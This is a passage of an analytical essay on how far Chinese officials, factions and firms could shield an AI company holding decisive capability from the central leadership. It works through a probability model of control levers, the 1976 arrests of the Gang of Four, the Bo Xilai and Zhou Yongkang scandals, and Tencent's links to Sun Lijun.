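But this kind of bargaining has limits. Mertha expects very little deviation from the government's line on Taiwan and Tibet, and notes that the state backed its campaign against the spiritual movement Falun Gong with coercion. Non-governmental organisations survive partly by avoiding any appearance of threatening the political order. So officials can bargain over dams because the leadership doesn't see dams as a threat to its rule. It would probably see decisive AI as a threat, at least if it knew a firm had it.

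Mertha was also writing when Hu Jintao was in power, and Hu was a weaker leader than Xi Jinping. The Japan Forum on International Relations' *The End of Fragmented Authoritarianism?* (2021) examines how far policymaking under Xi has moved away from the model, using the programme to combine civilian and military industry as its test. But the idea of fragmentation doesn't require a weak centre. Kjeld Erik Brødsgaard, who studies the Party, says Western scholars widely agree that a strong Party-state holds the system together while other forces pull it apart.

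Zhang (2022), in *Agility Over Stability*, finds both unity and division in technology regulation. In her model, power is concentrated among the top leaders and firms are pliant, which fits unitary leverage. But the regulators are parochial, each looking after its own turf, and the top leaders are chronically short of information.

The shortage of information may be the more serious problem for the centre. The one person who can make all the officials with leverage over a firm act together has to learn about the firm mostly from those officials and from the firm itself. An official who wanted to protect the firm could report that its latest model was unremarkable, and the centre might then never issue an order for him to disobey.

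### Ministries, provinces and factions

Divisions inside the Party-state can run between ministries, between the centre and the provinces, or between factions. They are easy to confuse because each can produce the same visible result, such as a stalled investigation, even though a firm's protector wants something different in each case.

Ministries compete for jurisdiction, staff and money. This rivalry sometimes helps a firm, but it can also hurt, since two regulators that both claim authority over the firm may both punish it. Either way, a ministry can get what it wants without another leader losing power.

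Provincial leaders want growth, tax revenue and credit for a national champion. Zhejiang's officials therefore have good reasons to keep DeepSeek healthy, and they could delay or soften an unwelcome order from Beijing. But the centre decides what job a provincial leader gets next, and leaders would normally give up a company to save their careers. Their protection probably lasts only while it poses little risk to those careers.

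A faction wants its members to gain or keep power, which often requires other leaders to lose it. So a faction has a use for a firm's capability that a ministry or province, as an institution, doesn't have. It may also take much greater risks for the firm, because its members could lose their posts or their freedom if they are defeated.

In practice one official can have all of these motives. A provincial Party secretary with a seat on the Politburo might defend a local AI firm both to help the province's economy and to use the firm against a rival. The best test is probably how the firm's defenders respond to a clear order from the top leader. A ministry or a province would be expected to drop the firm, while a faction committed to the firm might look for ways around the order. No such order became public during the CAC's 2026 inquiry into DeepSeek, so we can't tell from that case what kind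 of division lay behind it.

### When division weakens leverage

How much leverage a divided Party-state loses depends on how many levers it needs at once. Suppose three officials each hold one lever over a firm, and each obeys an order from the centre with probability *p*, whatever the others do. If the centre needs all three levers, it succeeds with probability *p*³. If any one lever is enough, it fails only when all three officials refuse, so it succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)³. The figures below are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often Chinese officials comply.

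| How the three officials behave | All three levers needed | Any one lever enough |
|---|---|---|
| Each obeys 95% of the time, independently | 86% | over 99.9% |
| Each obeys 70% of the time, independently | 34% | 97% |
| One patron decides for two of them; each obeys 70% of the time | 49% | 91% |
| One patron decides for all three; he obeys 70% of the time | 70% | 70% |

If the centre needs every lever to work, it fails about one time in seven even when its officials are quite reliable, and it usually fails when each official is only 70% reliable. That unreliability hardly matters if any one lever is enough to stop the firm, so in that case the firm gains little from divisions among the officials.

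Stopping a firm probably takes only one or two levers. Investigators can detain the founder, or whoever runs the data centre can switch off the servers. Taking over a firm in working order is much harder. The nationalisation in *AI 2027* requires rival companies to share their methods, researchers to work for a single collective, and most of the new chips to go to one place. If each step depended on a different official, this would be close to the case in which the centre needs every lever. The 2020 to 2022 crackdown is good evidence that the Party-state can punish companies, but much weaker evidence that it can make them hand over their best work intact. The crackdown also hurt the wider Chinese internet industry, where investment fell from $49 billion in 2021 to $10 billion in 2022, according to a review of Zhang's book in *Washington Lawyer* (2024).

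An official who can block the others is as important as one whose lever the centre can't do without. Suppose any one of the three levers is enough and each holder independently obeys 70% of the time. The centre then has a 97% chance of success. If a fourth official can veto the action, and independently lets it go ahead 70% of the time, that chance drops to 68%. Some provincial Party secretaries may have such a veto over local cases, but they have much less power over investigators from Beijing.

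The calculation's least realistic assumption is that the officials act independently. Officials talk to one another, and some of them answer to the same patron. The last row of the table shows what happens when one patron decides for all three. Each official still obeys 70% of the time, but now they all obey or all refuse. Where one lever is enough, the centre's risk of failure rises from under 3% to 30%, because the levers no longer serve as backups for one another.

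A shared patron also makes success more likely when the centre needs every lever, because it has to win over only one man. He is most dangerous to the centre when it only wants to stop a firm, which the Party-state is otherwise best at.

The centre can defend itself fairly simply by keeping one lever out of the patron's reach. If he controls two of the officials and the third independently obeys 95% of the time, the chance of stopping the firm goes back up to 98.5%. To protect a firm against the centre, a faction would have to control, or be able to block, nearly every body that could stop the firm.

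Xi's dominance suggests that the officials who control the Party-state's levers usually share him as a patron. If so, nearly all of them should act together when he gives an order. But if he died or became incapacitated, they would all lose their common source of orders at once, and each would have to decide whom to obey.

### The arrests of October 1976

China went through something similar after Mao Zedong died on 9 September 1976. Mao had chosen Hua Guofeng as his successor. Hua's main opponents were the "Gang of Four": Mao's widow Jiang Qing, Zhang Chunqiao, Yao Wenyuan and Wang Hongwen, who had all become powerful during the Cultural Revolution. In *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion*, Torigian (2022) reconstructs their fall from memoirs and newly available documents. The main sequence of events is fairly clear, but many of the recollections come from the winning side, so their accounts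 of who was brave or decisive should be read with some caution.

The four-member Politburo Standing Committee was evenly split, with Hua and the old marshal Ye Jianying on one side and Zhang and Wang from the Gang on the other. But Hua could probably have won a vote in the full Politburo, because at least six of its members in Beijing knew of the plan to move against the Gang and supported it.

Hua chose not to hold one. He and his allies talked privately, one on one or in small groups. Several leaders knew something was coming, but only a very small group planned the arrests. Many of those who wanted action thought it best to leave Jiang Qing free. According to a close colleague, Marshal Ye first planned to wait a while and then criticise the Gang at an enlarged Politburo meeting.

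A meeting was risky because the Gang might appeal to the Central Committee, which formally chose the Politburo. Chen Yun, a Party elder, went through the list of members and concluded that Hua couldn't be sure of winning. The conspirators also had in mind a Soviet precedent from 1957, when most of the Presidium, the equivalent of the Politburo, tried to remove Nikita Khrushchev. The defence minister, Georgii Zhukov, used military aircraft to bring Central Committee members to Moscow, and they reversed the decision.

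The Soviet secret police had divided loyalties in that struggle as well. Their chief, Ivan Serov, owed his position to Khrushchev and addressed his reports to the Central Committee, so in practice Khrushchev saw them first. The secret police formally served the Soviet state, but Khrushchev's opponents thought they had come to serve him, and demanded that they answer to the whole Presidium.

In Beijing, the unit that mattered most was the Central Guards Bureau, which protected the top leaders. Its commander, Wang Dongxing, sided with Hua. On the night of 6 October his men arrested all four members of the Gang. The full Politburo had not voted on the arrests and heard the case against the four only afterwards. A Party plenum approved the purge nine months later. Jiang Qing wrote to Hua from custody that her captors claimed to be acting on his orders, and that she didn't know whether the Central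 Committee had made the decision.

Torigian thinks Hua would almost certainly not have risked the arrests without the army's support, although the army didn't make them. Before Mao's death, Ye had spoken separately to the heads of the army, navy and air force. On 5 October he told General Yang Chengwu to stay by the telephone and keep control of the armed forces. Members of the Beijing Garrison then helped occupy the central radio and television stations.

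The Gang had plenty of formal influence. Zhang headed the army's political department and was the political commissar of both the Nanjing Military Region and the Shanghai Garrison. He didn't think these posts gave him much power, and had asked his daughter who would listen if he gave a talk at the department. The Gang's allies also ran Shanghai, which had its own militia. Some of them wanted to fight after the arrests, but by 13 October one of the city's leaders, Ma Tianshui, had concluded that the militia couldn't resist the army, and Shanghai gave in.

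The Party-state's leverage clearly did not act as one here, since guards who were supposed to protect the whole leadership arrested half of the Standing Committee on behalf of the other half. Torigian argues more generally that when the Party's rules are ambiguous, soldiers and police have some freedom to choose which orders to obey, and they care about the prestige of whoever gives them. A table of official powers, like the one for AI firms, would have greatly overstated Zhang Chunqiao's control over the army.

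Hua needed the guards and the army's backing, as well as his own position as first vice chairman, which made his orders look legitimate. The plan would probably have failed if either Wang Dongxing or Ye had refused. It worked because both had joined the same group before anyone gave an order. This matches the pattern in the last row of the table, except that a few conspirators agreed among themselves instead of sharing a patron.

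The episode suggests that an AI firm should worry less about how many officials support it than about whom the people with guns and detention powers obey. A firm allied with the Gang would have had supporters in the propaganda system, in Shanghai and on the Standing Committee, but none of them could have stopped the guards. Hua's group could have protected a firm much better, at least for a time.

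The comparison is limited because the arrests came four weeks after the death of a leader whose authority had been absolute, and nobody had attempted them while he was alive. Torigian finds that in Leninist systems the army and the secret police don't overthrow a united civilian leadership, so these forces split only after the leaders do. While Xi remains dominant, a faction would find it much harder to use them against him.

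It is also unclear whether either side was a faction in the strict sense. *"Smashing the Gang of Four" Revisited*, an article that draws on participants' memoirs, describes two rival factions, but Torigian thinks the Gang were much less close than the Party later claimed and weren't acting as a coordinated group by the end of the Cultural Revolution. Hua's side was a coalition of people who wanted the same four rivals gone. So a shared enemy may be enough to divide the levers, even without lasting personal ties. But such a coalition is a poor long-term protector for a firm. Deng Xiaoping, who was under house arrest when the guards acted, had completely eclipsed Hua by 1981.

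## What Bo Xilai and Zhou Yongkang drew on

The third premise is that Chinese firms have served rival groups of leaders before. The two biggest political scandals of the 2010s are the obvious cases to check. Bo Xilai, the Party secretary of Chongqing, was a strong candidate for the Politburo Standing Committee until the leadership removed him in March 2012. Zhou Yongkang oversaw the police and the courts as a member of that committee until he retired that November. He was sentenced to life in prison in 2015 and was the most senior official to stand trial since the Gang of Four, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Former security chief Zhou Yongkang sentenced to life for corruption* (2015).

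Their cases also show that whether something counts as a factional resource depends on how leaders use it. Chongqing's police were doing ordinary police work when they tapped a suspected gangster's phone, but their equipment became a factional resource if they used it to listen to leaders from Beijing. Likewise, a bribe becomes a factional resource if a politician spends it on winning supporters or damaging a rival, but not if he spends it on a holiday. Practical control matters too, because a leader who needs somebody else to operate a resource can lose it when that person leaves.

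### Bo's base in Chongqing

Bo moved to Chongqing in 2007 after serving as minister of commerce, and joined the Politburo at about the same time. He had earlier been mayor of Dalian and governor of Liaoning province, and his father, Bo Yibo, had been one of the most powerful Party elders of the 1980s. In Chongqing he expanded the state's role in the economy and ran a campaign against organised crime that made him nationally famous. His most valuable resource was probably his post, which gave him authority over the city's police. He put them under Wang Lijun, who had worked for him in Liaoning.

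Businessmen supplied money. The best known is Xu Ming, who built a conglomerate in Dalian while Bo was in power there. In September 2013 a court in Jinan found that Bo had taken 20.44 million yuan in bribes, most of it from Xu, and had embezzled another 5 million. Caixin's *Jinan Court Gives Bo Xilai Life in Prison* (2013) reports that the judges rejected an allegation that Xu had paid 1.34 million yuan in air fares for Bo's wife and son.

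Most of the proven benefits went to Bo's family. The published findings don't show Bo using Xu's money to win over officials or harm a rival, so they are evidence of corruption but not of money used for factional politics. Bo may also have spent money on politics, but the trial was unlikely to reveal this because the prosecutors kept politics out of the case.

Other firms invested in connections. In *Betting on a Princeling*, the political scientist Yuhua Wang (2015) used board members' biographies to identify which of the 35 listed companies registered in Chongqing were politically connected. He counted a firm as connected if any board member worked or had worked for a government body, or had belonged to a legislature, a Party congress or the army. Most of the firms that lost value when Bo fell had acquired their ties to the national government after he arrived, usually by giving a board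 seat to a former regulator. Yuhua Wang concludes that Bo linked these companies to Beijing and that they were betting on his promotion.

The board appointments are better evidence that firms wanted something from Bo than that they gave him anything. A retired regulator on a company's board can help it get permits or loans, but he doesn't help the local Party secretary against his rivals. If Chongqing's companies did more for Bo, we couldn't tell from who sat on their boards.

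### The surveillance system

The closest thing Bo had to a technological resource was the city's surveillance system. Most of what outsiders know about its political use comes from an April 2012 *New York Times* article, *Ousted Chinese Leader Is Said to Have Spied on Other Top Officials* (Ansfield and Johnson 2012). The article describes a state-financed build-up that had begun several years earlier, officially to fight crime and keep the city stable. Wang Lijun designed the system. An official at a central government media outlet told the reporters that it covered everything from telephones to the internet.

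Bo and Wang Lijun also brought in outside experts. One was Fang Binxing, then president of the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, who is often called the father of the "Great Firewall", China's internet censorship system. State media had reported that Fang advised the city on a new police information centre that used cloud computing. Wang became a visiting professor at Fang's university in late 2011. None of this shows that Fang knew about the tapping of any leader, and the article doesn't claim that he did.

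The system could reach well beyond Chongqing. Li Zhuang, a Beijing lawyer defending someone caught in the crime campaign, called his client's wife and arranged to visit her in a hospital later that day. Chongqing police were waiting for him on the outskirts of Beijing, about 900 miles from their city. This is one of the more reliable parts of the article because Li told the story under his own name.

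The article's central claim is that someone listened in on a call with Hu Jintao, then the country's top leader, in August 2011. Ma Wen, the minister of supervision and a senior anti-corruption official, was speaking to Hu over a high-security landline from a state guesthouse in Chongqing when special devices detected the eavesdropping. According to the article, the discovery led to an investigation that helped bring Bo down. Two journalists said that in another incident that year, operatives were caught intercepting a conversation between Hu's office and Liu Guanglei, whom Wang Lijun had replaced as Chongqing's police chief.

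Nearly a dozen people with Party ties confirmed the wiretapping, which is a lot of sources for a story about Chinese elite politics. But all of them spoke anonymously, and many may have been repeating the same internal account. By April 2012, anyone close to the leadership also had a reason to make Bo look dangerous. Some details have much weaker support. For instance, the claim that Bo tried to tap almost every senior leader who visited Chongqing comes from one political analyst, who got it from a colonel he had dined with.

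Bo's intent is also unclear. Ansfield and Johnson write that he ordered the monitoring of the landline, but also that Beijing was angry about the tapping of Hu "whether intentionally or not". Perhaps the police routinely listened to every call from the guesthouse and caught Hu by accident. Other outlets, including PBS NewsHour in *Ousted Leader Bo Xilai Reported to Have Wiretapped China's President*, relayed the newspaper's reporting without independently confirming it.

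The sources predicted that the authorities would leave wiretapping out of the charges against Bo because admitting it would be too damaging. Prosecutors charged him only with bribery, embezzlement and abuse of power.

The charges against Wang Lijun did include illegal surveillance. Prosecutors accused him of using "technical reconnaissance measures" on many people, either without approval or with forged approval documents, according to Beijing Review (2012). China Daily's *Details of the trials of Wang Lijun* (2012) adds that this had gone on since 2010. The published accounts don't name the targets. The court heard the abuse-of-power charge in closed session because it involved state secrets, a court spokesman told Shanghai Daily.

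The public record therefore supports part of the newspaper's account. A court found that Wang Lijun, Chongqing's police chief, had abused his power, and the accusations included illegal surveillance. No court publicly found that he had wiretapped Hu or that Bo had told him to. The finding against Wang also deserves some caution because the only account of his trial came from the court through the state news agency, as Radio Free Asia's *Wang Gets 15 Years* points out.

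### Wang Lijun's flight

Bo's network broke because he and Wang Lijun fell out over the murder of Neil Heywood, a British businessman who died in a Chongqing hotel in November 2011. According to the official account, Wang knew that Bo's wife, Gu Kailai, was a major suspect and at first protected her, but later reopened the case. When Wang spoke to Bo about her involvement, Bo slapped him. The South China Morning Post's *Xinhua report confirms rumours around Chongqing murder* notes that the 6,000-word official account never mentioned Bo by name.

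Wang Lijun was in trouble with Beijing too. Ansfield and Johnson report, again from unnamed sources, that the CCDI had up to four teams in Chongqing by early 2012, two of them undercover. One line of inquiry was his possible role in a bribery case in Liaoning. A Party academic with ties to Bo told them that Wang Lijun had filed two complaints with the CCDI, the first anonymously and the second under his own name. In both, he accused Bo of opposing the Party's central authorities and of having central leaders wiretapped. The CCDI declined to investigate at the time.

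If the academic was right, the man who ran the system gave the centre a detailed accusation against Bo, and the centre did nothing with it, perhaps because accusations against Politburo members were common, or because acting on one was dangerous.

Bo then removed Wang Lijun as police chief. On 6 February 2012 Wang fled to the American consulate in Chengdu, where he talked mostly about Heywood's death. He left voluntarily soon afterwards, into the custody of the central authorities. But a foreign government now knew about the murder allegation, so the leadership could no longer deal with it quietly.

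Bo lost his post in Chongqing on 15 March, a day after Premier Wen Jiabao publicly told the city's leaders to learn from the incident. He lost his seats on the Politburo and the Central Committee in April. In August a court gave Gu a suspended death sentence for the murder, and in September another court sentenced Wang Lijun to 15 years. Bo's trial ended on 22 September 2013 with a life sentence for bribery, 15 years for embezzlement and seven for abuse of power, according to The National's *Bo Xilai sentenced to life in prison*. The abuse-of-power conviction covered his handling of the murder allegation and of Wang Lijun's flight. A higher court rejected his appeal the following month.

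Ansfield and Johnson report that Wang Lijun, Bo's police chief, also used the system to tap Bo and his wife, and that tensions between the two men peaked when Bo found out. After the authorities arrested Wang, Bo detained the specialist who had done the tapping. Because Wang ran the system, he could learn his patron's secrets as easily as a rival's, and once he thought Bo would sacrifice him, he had a motive to defect and information to offer.

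It is unclear how much the surveillance contributed to Bo's fall, since the murder his wife committed would probably have ended his career anyway. But if the reports are accurate, wiretapping Hu did Bo more harm than good, because it gave the central leadership proof of his ambitions and led investigators to pursue the one man who could expose him.

### What investors expected

Share prices give a rough measure of how much firms stood to lose when Bo fell. In *The Impacts of Political Uncertainty on Asset Prices* (2017), Liu, Shu and Wei studied 1,862 non-financial companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen over the three days around Wen's remarks. The average share price fell 5.03%, and about 87% of the companies lost value.

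To find out which firms suffered most, the economists compared each share's return with what its past behaviour would predict. They estimated a share's usual relationship to the market from August 2011 to early February 2012, before Wang Lijun fled. The abnormal return on a given day is then

abnormal return = *R* − (*α* + *βM*),

where *R* is the share's actual return, *M* is the market's return that day, and *α* and *β* describe the usual relationship. Adding up the three days gives the firm's total abnormal return.

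The economists measured a firm's political sensitivity by how strongly its shares had reacted to past central bank announcements, how much of its home province's investment came from state enterprises, and how many of its directors had worked for the government or the army. On a combined measure, the most sensitive third of firms lost 0.86 percentage points more than the least sensitive third. Political sensitivity had a clear effect on private firms, but the economists could detect none on companies owned by the central government. A plausible reason is that whoever wins a power struggle will control those companies.

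A share price can fall because investors expect lower profits or because they demand a higher return for taking more risk. Analysts' profit forecasts didn't fall more for the sensitive firms than for others, but the sensitive firms' share prices became more volatile. Liu and colleagues conclude that investors were mainly reacting to uncertainty about who would rule China, with a change of leadership a few months away.

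They separately analyzed firms connected to Bo, meaning those with a director who had worked in a Chongqing government agency. These firms lost roughly 1.4 to 1.7 percentage points more than others, without any extra rise in volatility, as one would expect if investors thought the firms had only lost a useful connection. Firms with directors from Liaoning's government or the Ministry of Commerce, where Bo had served earlier, showed no significant difference.

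Yuhua Wang used a similar method over five days and compared Bo's fall with that of Chen Liangyu, the Shanghai Party secretary dismissed in 2006. Chen had spent his whole career in Shanghai.

| Event | Group of firms | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|
| Bo's fall, three days | Firms anywhere with a director from a Chongqing agency | 1.4 to 1.7 points worse than other firms |
| Bo's fall, five days | Chongqing firms with national ties | −2.91% |
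| Bo's fall, five days | Chongqing firms with local ties | −1.66%, not statistically significant |
| Chen's fall, five days | Shanghai firms with local ties | −2.29% |
| Chen's fall, five days | Shanghai firms with national ties | No negative effect |

The two studies' estimates of the effect of local ties in Chongqing are close in size, though their conclusions about whether those ties mattered seem to differ. With only 35 companies, Yuhua Wang would have had trouble detecting a loss of 1.66% even if it was real. The small sample also makes his contrast between national and local ties in Chongqing less certain than it appears.

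The 5% fall across the market is weak evidence about Bo, because Wen said at the same press conference that house prices were still too high and that the government would keep its controls on the property market. That was bad news for many companies, and property firms were the most sensitive on the central bank measure. The extra loss at firms with Chongqing ties is stronger evidence, though many of them were presumably based there and would have suffered from any change in the city's policies.

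If these estimates are roughly right, investors didn't think Bo's fall would ruin the connected firms. A 1.5% loss is what we would expect if they gave each firm a 1.5% chance of becoming worthless and expected no effect otherwise. They may have marked the shares down in February, when Wang Lijun fled, so the full loss was probably larger. But employing a former Chongqing official is a weak tie compared with financing the Party secretary's family, as Xu Ming did. Xu was detained within days of Bo's dismissal and died in prison in 2015. A firm that committed decisive AI to a faction would be much more like Xu than like the companies in these studies.

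### Zhou's posts and protégés

Zhou Yongkang's resources came from a long career inside the system, where in each post he left behind officials who owed him their careers. He spent his early decades in the oil industry and became deputy general manager of China National Petroleum Corporation, the country's largest oil company. Later he was Party secretary of Sichuan, then minister of public security. From 2007 he sat on the Standing Committee and headed the Party's commission for political and legal affairs.

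According to China Daily's *Zhou Yongkang sentenced to life imprisonment* (2015), the court found that Zhou had told two protégés, Jiang Jiemin and Li Chuncheng, to help other people's businesses. Jiang was an oil executive who later headed the central body that supervises state companies, and Li was a senior Party official in Sichuan. The businesses made about 2.14 billion yuan illegally, and the state lost 1.49 billion.

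The court also found that Zhou and his family had taken bribes of about 130 million yuan. Less than 1% went to Zhou himself. His wife and son received the rest, and he learned of it only afterwards. Zhou told the court that the people who bribed his family "were actually coming after the power I held". This fits Miller's description of Zhou's circle as a corruption ring, since business people paid the family and Zhou's protégés gave out favours. The published verdict does not describe members of the circle working together to remove a rival or put someone in office.

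The other charge was leaking state secrets. The court found that Zhou had given six documents to Cao Yongzheng, a private individual whom the Chinese press described as a mystic and fortune-teller, and that the leak "did not have very serious consequences". Secret documents can be useful in factional politics because they can reveal what colleagues are planning or whom investigators are watching, but by the court's account Zhou wasn't using these against anyone. That account may well be incomplete, since the trial was closed to the public and the documents remain secret.

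Zhou's fall took much longer than Bo's. He retired at the Party congress of November 2012, and Li Chuncheng came under investigation the next month. Jiang Jiemin followed in September 2013 and Li Dongsheng, a deputy minister of public security, in December. The Party did not announce that it was investigating Zhou until July 2014. It expelled him that December, and prosecutors charged him on 3 April 2015. He pleaded guilty at a one-day trial on 22 May and was sentenced on 11 June. By January 2015 his case was one of 30 cases involving former high-ranking officials that had gone to prosecutors, according to the chronology in China Daily's *Zhou Yongkang sentenced to life in prison* (2015).

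Investigators worked from the edge of Zhou's network towards the middle. The Irish Times' *Chinese court launches broadside against disgraced official* describes a wave of arrests in his power base and infers that investigators were deliberately targeting his network. Each arrest removed a possible protector and created a potential witness against him. Jiang appeared at Zhou's trial.

The timing suggests that Zhou was hard to act against while he held his post and much easier afterwards. As the senior official overseeing the security system, he could have known about, delayed or blocked many cases against his people. He lost those powers the day he retired, and his successor took them over without a seat on the Standing Committee. However, Zhou had never controlled the CCDI, so the central leaders could use it against him if they agreed to do so.

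Zhou's influence may have partly outlasted his time in office. Reuters' *China supreme court accuses ex-security chief of trampling on law* reports that in March 2015, more than two years after he retired, the Supreme People's Court was still urging its officers to "completely eliminate" his effect on the courts' work. Judges loyal to him may still have been in place, but the announcement alone is little evidence of resistance, because Chinese institutions usually announce such clean-ups after a powerful official falls.

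Some analysts thought that the leadership had divided over Zhou's punishment. *The "Big Tiger's" Curtain Call* (2015), a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, took the secret trial as a sign of this and called further arrests of comparable leaders unlikely for the foreseeable future. The next month the Party expelled Guo Boxiong, a retired vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, so if there was a split, it didn't restrain Xi for long.

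### The alleged pact

Many accounts of the period describe Bo and Zhou as allies, and some say that they planned to take power together. The evidence for an alliance is much better than the evidence for such a plan.

Hong Kong Free Press calls Bo Zhou's political ally. Ansfield and Johnson report that Zhou was said to have backed Bo to succeed him, which would have given Bo the security portfolio and a Standing Committee seat. The exchange would have been natural, since a retiring security chief needs a successor who won't investigate him, and Bo needed support from someone already on the committee. But people would tell this kind of story about two powerful men who later fell, whether or not it was true.

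In the same article, an analyst claimed that Bo had tried to tap Zhou's phone and said Bo wanted to be extremely clear about what leaders thought of him. If both reports are right, Bo didn't trust his most important supporter. That wouldn't rule out an alliance, but it would make a close conspiracy less likely.

The evidence for a coup attempt is weaker. In March 2012, soon after Bo's dismissal, rumours spread online that he and Zhou had tried to seize power. Radio Free Asia's *China Accuses Former Security Chief, Jailed Chongqing Boss of Unofficial Political Activity* calls these rumours unconfirmed. Liu and colleagues show that Chinese searches for "revolution" rose from almost none to a sharp peak on 21 March, so the rumours reached a large audience or at least coincided with a wave of public anxiety. But we can't infer from search figures whether any troops or police moved, and neither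 man's published charges mention a coup.

Official language became more political after both men were in custody. In its March 2015 report, the Supreme People's Court accused Zhou, Bo and others of damaging Party unity and conducting "non-organizational political activities", a phrase it didn't explain. A professor at the Central Party School said he had never come across it in his studies, according to China Daily's *SPC uses novel rhetoric in new corruption allegations* (2015), and other analysts guessed it meant political conduct that evaded the Party's supervision. South China Morning Post's *China's Supreme Court takes aim at disgraced Zhou Yongkang and Bo Xilai* reports speculation that the two had formed factions. But the court listed the men together without saying that they had acted together, and the passage was part of an appeal for discipline among court staff, not a verdict.

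The accusations then grew. In remarks published in November 2016, Xi condemned "political conspiracy" by a few senior officials and said the cases of five fallen leaders, including Zhou and Bo, had revealed serious political problems. At the October 2017 Party congress, Liu Shiyu, then head of the securities regulator, said that Bo, Zhou and four others had plotted to usurp the Party's leadership and seize state power. Neither Xi nor Liu published evidence for these accusations.

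Xi may have known things that the courts kept secret. But he had a strong interest in presenting his purges as the defeat of a plot, and the charge became more serious as his position became more secure. The later statements are therefore good evidence of how the Party wanted its members to see Bo and Zhou, but weak evidence of what the two men had done. Zhou probably favoured Bo's promotion, but it is unknown whether they had agreed on anything further.

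### How far the analogy goes

Bo relied on subordinates to run a local technical system for him, and he lost control of it when he fell out with the most important of them. Zhou had direct authority over his resources and didn't depend on a single operator, but that authority came with his post and passed to someone else when he retired. He was left with protégés whom investigators could arrest one at a time.

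Neither man depended on a private firm for a capability that the state lacked. Public money paid for Chongqing's surveillance system, police officers operated it, and the one adviser whom the *New York Times* named was the president of a state university. Other places were buying similar technology, but the media official told Ansfield and Johnson that not everyone dared to monitor the central leaders. The centre's own equipment was good enough to catch Bo. His advantage, if he had one, came from his willingness to use ordinary police equipment on people whom other officials left alone.

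These cases only partly support the third premise. Business people served both men, but the courts' findings are about money, most of which went to the leaders' families. There is no public evidence that a company gave either man technology to use against a rival. A firm with decisive AI could offer far more than Xu Ming did, and the centre might have nothing comparable with which to detect or resist it, so these cases can't show how the centre would respond.

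The Bo and Zhou cases are more informative about what happens to the people who supply a faction. Xu Ming, Wang Lijun and Jiang Jiemin all went to prison, and their patrons couldn't protect them. Fang Binxing never faced public charges over Chongqing. He may have done nothing wrong, but he was also useful to many parts of the Party-state and didn't depend on Bo. An AI firm that sold its services widely might be safe for the same reason, but it would then have little to offer one faction exclusively.

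## Technology and AI firms with patrons in the leadership

The police ran Bo Xilai's surveillance system, but by the end of the decade private companies held data on Chinese citizens that no city police force could have collected. Tencent's WeChat, for example, had 1.2 billion monthly users by early 2021. More recent cases are therefore a fairer test of the premise that Chinese firms have served rival groups of leaders.

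### Dependence, leakage and alliance

News reports often use the word "ties" for three different relations between a company and a politician. The most common is dependence, in which a firm needs an official's favour, perhaps to get a permit or meet investors, and the official gets money or credit for local growth in return. He doesn't gain a capability he could use against a colleague.

Leakage occurs when an employee passes data or services to an official without the company deciding to do so. This might help the official a great deal in a power struggle, but it ends if the employee resigns or gets caught.

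In an alliance, the firm itself commits its capability to a faction. Its managers must do this knowingly, and the faction's officials must want more than money.

Leakage and alliance can look the same from outside. Managers who had agreed to share data with a politician would have reason to blame an employee once investigators arrived. The Party, for its part, may wrongly describe an ordinary favour as part of a conspiracy. The safest approach is to place each case at the lowest point on the scale that explains the well-supported facts.

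### Tencent and Sun Lijun

In February 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities were holding Zhang Feng, who handled government relations for Tencent (Fox Business ran the full report as *Tencent executive held by China over links to corruption case*). Its unnamed sources said that anti-corruption investigators had been looking into Zhang since early 2020 and suspected him of giving WeChat data to Sun Lijun, a vice-minister of public security. Investigators were reportedly still trying to find out what kind of data Zhang might have shared and what Sun might have done with it, and the sources didn't claim that Sun had used WeChat against a rival.

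Zhang had spent most of his career in the Party's Organisation Department and joined Tencent only in 2018. He must have known many important officials, which is presumably why Tencent wanted him. Those contacts would also have made it easy for him to do an official a private favour.

Tencent confirmed the investigation but said it concerned "personal corruption" and had nothing to do with WeChat. BusinessLIVE's *China holds Tencent exec on corruption charges, company says* adds that the company declined to elaborate. Tencent also said Zhang had never held a senior executive position, although a city government near Beijing had called him a vice-president when he met its mayor in 2018. His rank matters because a vice-president's dealings with a minister would be harder to dismiss as private misconduct. Tencent knew more about Zhang's work than outsiders did, but almost any company would deny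 such a report even if it were true.

Nobody had accused Tencent's founder, Pony Ma, of anything. A person with knowledge of the matter told reporters that Ma had been free to leave China and had travelled to Singapore the year before, according to Taipei Times. Investors weren't very worried. South China Morning Post's *Tencent executive under investigation for ties to China’s disgraced deputy police chief* reports that Tencent's shares closed down only 0.5% that day.

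As a vice-minister of public security, Sun could have demanded WeChat data officially, but an official request creates a record that other officials can find. If he wanted to read the messages of people he had no authority to watch, asking a friend at Tencent would have been much safer. This is a guess at his motive, but the Chongqing wiretaps, if the reports are right, were also an unauthorised use of police technology.

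The Party's discipline agency, the CCDI, expelled Sun from the Party in September 2021 and accused him of forming a cabal to take control of key departments. It also accused him of keeping a private stash of confidential materials, according to Radio Free Asia's *China's Ruling Party Accuses Former Top Security Official of 'Takeover' Bid*. The stash could have included WeChat data, but there is no public evidence that it did.

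A year later a court gave Sun a suspended death sentence. *Ex-security official given sentence for corruption* (Yang, 2022) lists his crimes as taking more than 646 million yuan in bribes, manipulating share prices and illegally possessing two guns. This state media account doesn't mention Tencent or any personal data. The prosecutors may have had no evidence about WeChat, or they may have preferred to leave it out, as they apparently did with the wiretapping in Bo Xilai's case. It is unclear what happened to Zhang.

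Courts sentenced five of Sun's associates in the same week, including a former justice minister and the former police chiefs of Shanghai and Chongqing. Yang describes them as members of his clique. The Vibes (2022) reports that the CCDI also accused Liu Yanping, formerly a senior figure in the Ministry of State Security, of having "participated in Sun Lijun's political gang". These claims come from the people who brought Sun down, and the published verdict covers bribery, share dealing and guns. But if the claims are accurate, Sun led a faction that controlled police in several places, and he may have had a source inside China's most important messaging app.

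The Tencent case is best classified as suspected leakage. It would count as an alliance only if Tencent's managers had known about the transfers and approved them, and even the newspaper's sources did not allege that.

### Ant Group's shareholders

The authorities halted Ant Group's listing in November 2020, less than two days before its shares were due to start trading. The sale would have raised $34.4 billion. Ant's co-founder, Jack Ma, had criticised China's financial regulators in a speech on 24 October, and the regulators were already seriously concerned about Ant. It had lent to nearly half a billion people, but state banks supplied most of the money and bore most of the risk.

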